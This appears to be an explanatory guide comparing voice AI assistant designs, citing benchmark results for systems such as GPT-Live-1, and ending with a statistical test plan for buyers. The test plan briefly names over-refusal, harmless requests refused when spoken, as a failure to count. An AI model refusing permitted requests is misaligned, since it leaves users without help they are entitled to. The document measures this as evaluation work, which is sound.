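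The 5-point difference between 79.9 and Sierra's 85 doesn't reliably measure the gap between spoken and typed requests. The leaderboard has no typed scores, and a product can score 15 points lower there than in Sierra's runs. The text models behind the 85% are also older than the leading voice models. Astra's score on the typed tasks, at the same effort, would be a current baseline for GPT-Live-1.

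The two columns of task scores also show how much task difficulty matters. Gemini 3.8 Live completed 93% of the live-call tasks but only 30% of the τ-Voice tasks. It could be a good, inexpensive choice for booking appointments but a poor one for settling a disputed bill. Spoken reasoning scores can't substitute for task scores, since GPT-Realtime-2 at high effort gets 96.6% on Big Bench Audio but 39.8% on τ-Voice.

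### What GPT-Live hands over

GPT-Live handles the parts of a conversation that depend on timing, such as quick exchanges and acknowledging what the user says. It passes requests that need a web search, longer reasoning or work with other software to the text model, and it can keep talking while that model works.

The benefit is largest where earlier voice models did worst. The Decoder's *ChatGPT can now listen and talk at the same time* gives OpenAI's figures for the launch version, which used GPT-5.5. The telecom scores are approximate and come from OpenAI's own variant of the τ-Voice tasks.

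| Test | Advanced Voice Mode | GPT-Live-1, high setting |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 45.3% | 84.2% |
| BrowseComp, facts that take a long search | 0.7% | 75.2% |
| Telecom support | about 30% | about 65% |

ChatGPT Voice clearly got much better at hard questions. The Decoder writes that the intelligence gap appears to be closing. This is plausible, but confirming it would require GPT-5.5's typed scores.

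The text model accounts for much of a voice assistant's performance. In the telecom test, GPT-Live-1 completed about 37% of the tasks on the Instant setting and 65% on High, but the average task took about 225 seconds on Instant and 385 on High. On the November leaderboard, pairing GPT-Live-1 with Astra at medium effort instead of Sol at low effort raised its τ-Voice score by 15 points. A buyer who knows only that an assistant uses GPT-Live-1 can't tell which of these results to expect.

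A system that delegates can also shorten the answer too much, in addition to relaying the question badly. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* includes sample code that prompts the text model to reply in two short spoken sentences. That length suits a conversation, but a correct answer with three important exceptions may lose one of them. A tester who can see the text model's replies can compare them with what the user hears.

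### Choosing between the designs

The choice between a cascade, a speech-native model that does its own reasoning, and delegation depends on the work and on the particular product.

| | Cascade | Speech-native model | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy depends on | the transcript and the text model | the voice model's own ability | what the voice model hands over, and the text model |
| Delay | recognition, reasoning and synthesis add up | often short, longer with reasoning | quick first words, but the answer may take longer |
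| Cost | all three parts | one model | the voice model and the text model |
| Tone of voice | lost in an ordinary transcript | available, though the model may not use it | available to the voice model, but the text model gets only what is written down |

A voice assistant's design alone is a poor predictor of its accuracy. *Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes a test in which people carry out the same task, such as ordering a takeaway, with two anonymous systems and then choose the one they prefer. A conversation counts as a success only if the system makes the correct final tool call. In a selection from Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard*, both cascades and speech-native models have good and bad results.

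| System | Design | Tasks completed (%) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0, high effort | speech-native | 94.7 | 91.5–96.8 |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1, high effort | speech-native | 91.5 | 87.7–94.3 |
| ElevenLabs Agents | cascade | 90.5 | 86.7–93.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, minimal effort | speech-native | 74.6 | 69.4–79.2 |
| Deepgram Voice Agent | cascade | 73.7 | 68.5–78.2 |
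| Inworld Realtime | cascade | 69.9 | 64.3–75.0 |
| Nova 2.0 Sonic | speech-native | 57.1 | 51.1–62.9 |

The text model doesn't explain the differences between the cascades. The leaderboard lists Gemini 2.5 Flash as the text model in ElevenLabs' system, but the August announcement names GPT-4o mini. Inworld uses Gemini 2.5 Flash and Deepgram uses GPT-4o mini, and both had task completion rates at least 16 points below ElevenLabs'. The rest of the system, including the recogniser and the software that connects the parts, must matter a good deal. It may also have helped ElevenLabs that its tools were registered in advance, while the other two systems received theirs at the start of each session.

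The system people liked most was not the most reliable. In August, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live at minimal effort had the highest preference score, with an Elo of 1,046 compared with 908 for Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0. On the usual Elo scale, people would choose Gemini over Grok about 69% of the time, although its task completion rate was 20 percentage points lower. Artificial Analysis found that people tended to prefer fast replies and natural voices, and that some calls sounded successful even though the final tool call had failed.

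A cascade's first weakness is the transcript. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured word error rates of 1.6% to 2.5% for the three best recognisers on the kind of speech that voice agents receive. At 1.6%, the transcript of a customer who says 300 words would contain about five errors on average. Most will be harmless, but an error in an order number can end the call. Such errors are easy to find in a cascade because they appear in the transcript.

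The usual argument against cascades is that they are slow. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested tool use with speakers who hesitated and corrected themselves. Its cascade took 10.12 seconds to respond, while the fastest speech-native model, Gemini Live 3.1, took 4.25 seconds. However, the cascade took its turn every time, while Gemini did so only 78% of the time, leaving some users without a reply. These figures come from one cascade, and a commercial one may be much faster.

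The time to first audio can make a system that delegates seem faster than it is. The system may say "Let me check that" after one second but take twenty to give the answer. A buyer should time both, because the first delay affects how natural the conversation feels and the second affects how long the job takes.

The costs on the November leaderboard are based on 40 Big Bench Audio questions, scaled up to an hour of input. A long support call with tool results and a detailed system prompt may cost more or less. For GPT-Live-1, OpenAI charges developers $0.05 a minute, or $3 an hour, for the voice model alone, and the text model costs extra. For a business, the cost per completed task is more useful than the cost per hour, since a failed call often means paying a person to sort it out.

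Losing the tone of voice matters little for most requests in the Talk Arena sample, but it matters more for a tutor, a crisis line or a companion, where an ordinary transcript leaves out something the assistant should respond to. A speech-native model doesn't fully solve this, because models that can recognize a child's voice when asked often don't adjust their replies to it. When a voice model delegates to a background model, the background model can account for distress in the user's voice only if the voice model describes it in writing.

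A cascade is a reasonable starting point when accuracy on plain words matters most and the tester needs to inspect every step. A speech-native model is better suited to quick, simple exchanges, and delegation to conversations that mix small talk with hard questions. The results above include exceptions to all three recommendations, so the final choice should be based on a test.

### A test plan

Published scores are a weak guide to how well a voice assistant will handle a particular user's requests. *DUPLEXWORLD* (Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial voice systems on 144 scenarios in banking, insurance, travel, healthcare, logistics and pedestrian navigation. One system's success rate ranged from 20.0% to 67.4% across these subjects, and the highest average for any system was 49.0%.

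The test should therefore begin with the buyer's own requests. About 400 ordinary requests are enough to detect a moderately large gap, and they should include the names, dates and order numbers that real users will say. The tester writes down the correct outcome for each request before the test. If the assistant is supposed to change something, the outcome is the final state of the booking or account, regardless of what the assistant says it did.

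Real users should make the recordings on their own phones, in the places where they would normally call. The speakers should represent the accents and ages of the intended users, with several people in each group. The tester should ideally give them a situation and let them ask in their own words, then type exactly what each person said, including self-corrections, so that each recording has a matching text version. If the aim is to choose between typing and talking, a third version, written as the same person would type it, shows what users would gain or lose.

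The tester should send the typed version to the product's own text mode and, if possible, to the text model behind the voice product, with the same system prompt, tools and reasoning effort. The tester should also record the model versions and the date.

Each request needs three runs in spoken form and three in typed form, because a single run doesn't show how consistently an assistant succeeds. Hugging Face's *A New Framework for Evaluating Voice Agents (EVA)* describes a test that runs each scenario three times and reports the chance of at least one success and the chance that all three runs succeed. If an assistant completes a task 80% of the time and the runs are independent, it will succeed at least once in three attempts 99% of the time, but all three times only 51% of the time (0.8³). The second figure matters to people who use the assistant repeatedly, such as someone who phones their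 bank once a month.

The tester should set the limits before seeing any results. The limits below are examples for a general customer-service assistant. A medical or financial assistant would need stricter limits.

| Behaviour | What to count | Example limit |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | typed score minus spoken score | 95% confident that the gap is below 5 points |
| Names, numbers and dates | values captured correctly in all three runs | at least 95% |
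| Ordinary instructions | typed compliance minus spoken compliance | 95% confident that the gap is below 5 points |
| Essential instructions, such as asking before a cancellation | any spoken run that breaks one | none |
| Harmful requests | refused when typed, answered when spoken | none in 200 |
| Harmless requests that resemble them | answered when typed, refused when spoken | no more than 6 in 200 |

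For the accuracy limit, the tester can count a request as right if at least two of its three runs are right. Suppose 24 of 400 requests are right only when typed and 16 only when spoken. The gap is 2 points, and the upper limit is

2.0 + 1.645 × 100 × √(40 − 8²/400)/400 ≈ 4.6 points

The assistant passes. With 100 requests and the same proportions, the upper limit would be about 7.2 points, and the assistant would fail because the test would be too small to rule out a larger gap. The three runs of one request don't count as three separate requests because they tend to succeed or fail together.

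Refusals need their own test items because ordinary customer requests include few that an assistant should refuse. If a test of 200 harmful requests finds no dangerous flips, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5% (the 95% upper confidence bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/200)). For these requests, the tester should count a harmful answer even if it appears in only one of the three spoken runs, because a majority vote would hide it.

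OpenAI says that GPT-Live-1 supplies both a transcript and the text of its replies, which helps locate a failure. If the transcript is correct and the background model answers it correctly as text, the fault lies in the handover or the spoken reply.

A pass applies only to the version tested. OpenAI plans to replace the model behind GPT-Live as new ones come out, so the answers can change while the product keeps its name and voice. A tester who keeps the recordings and typed versions can repeat the whole test after each update, and a smaller set of new requests will show whether the assistant does well only on requests used in earlier tests.
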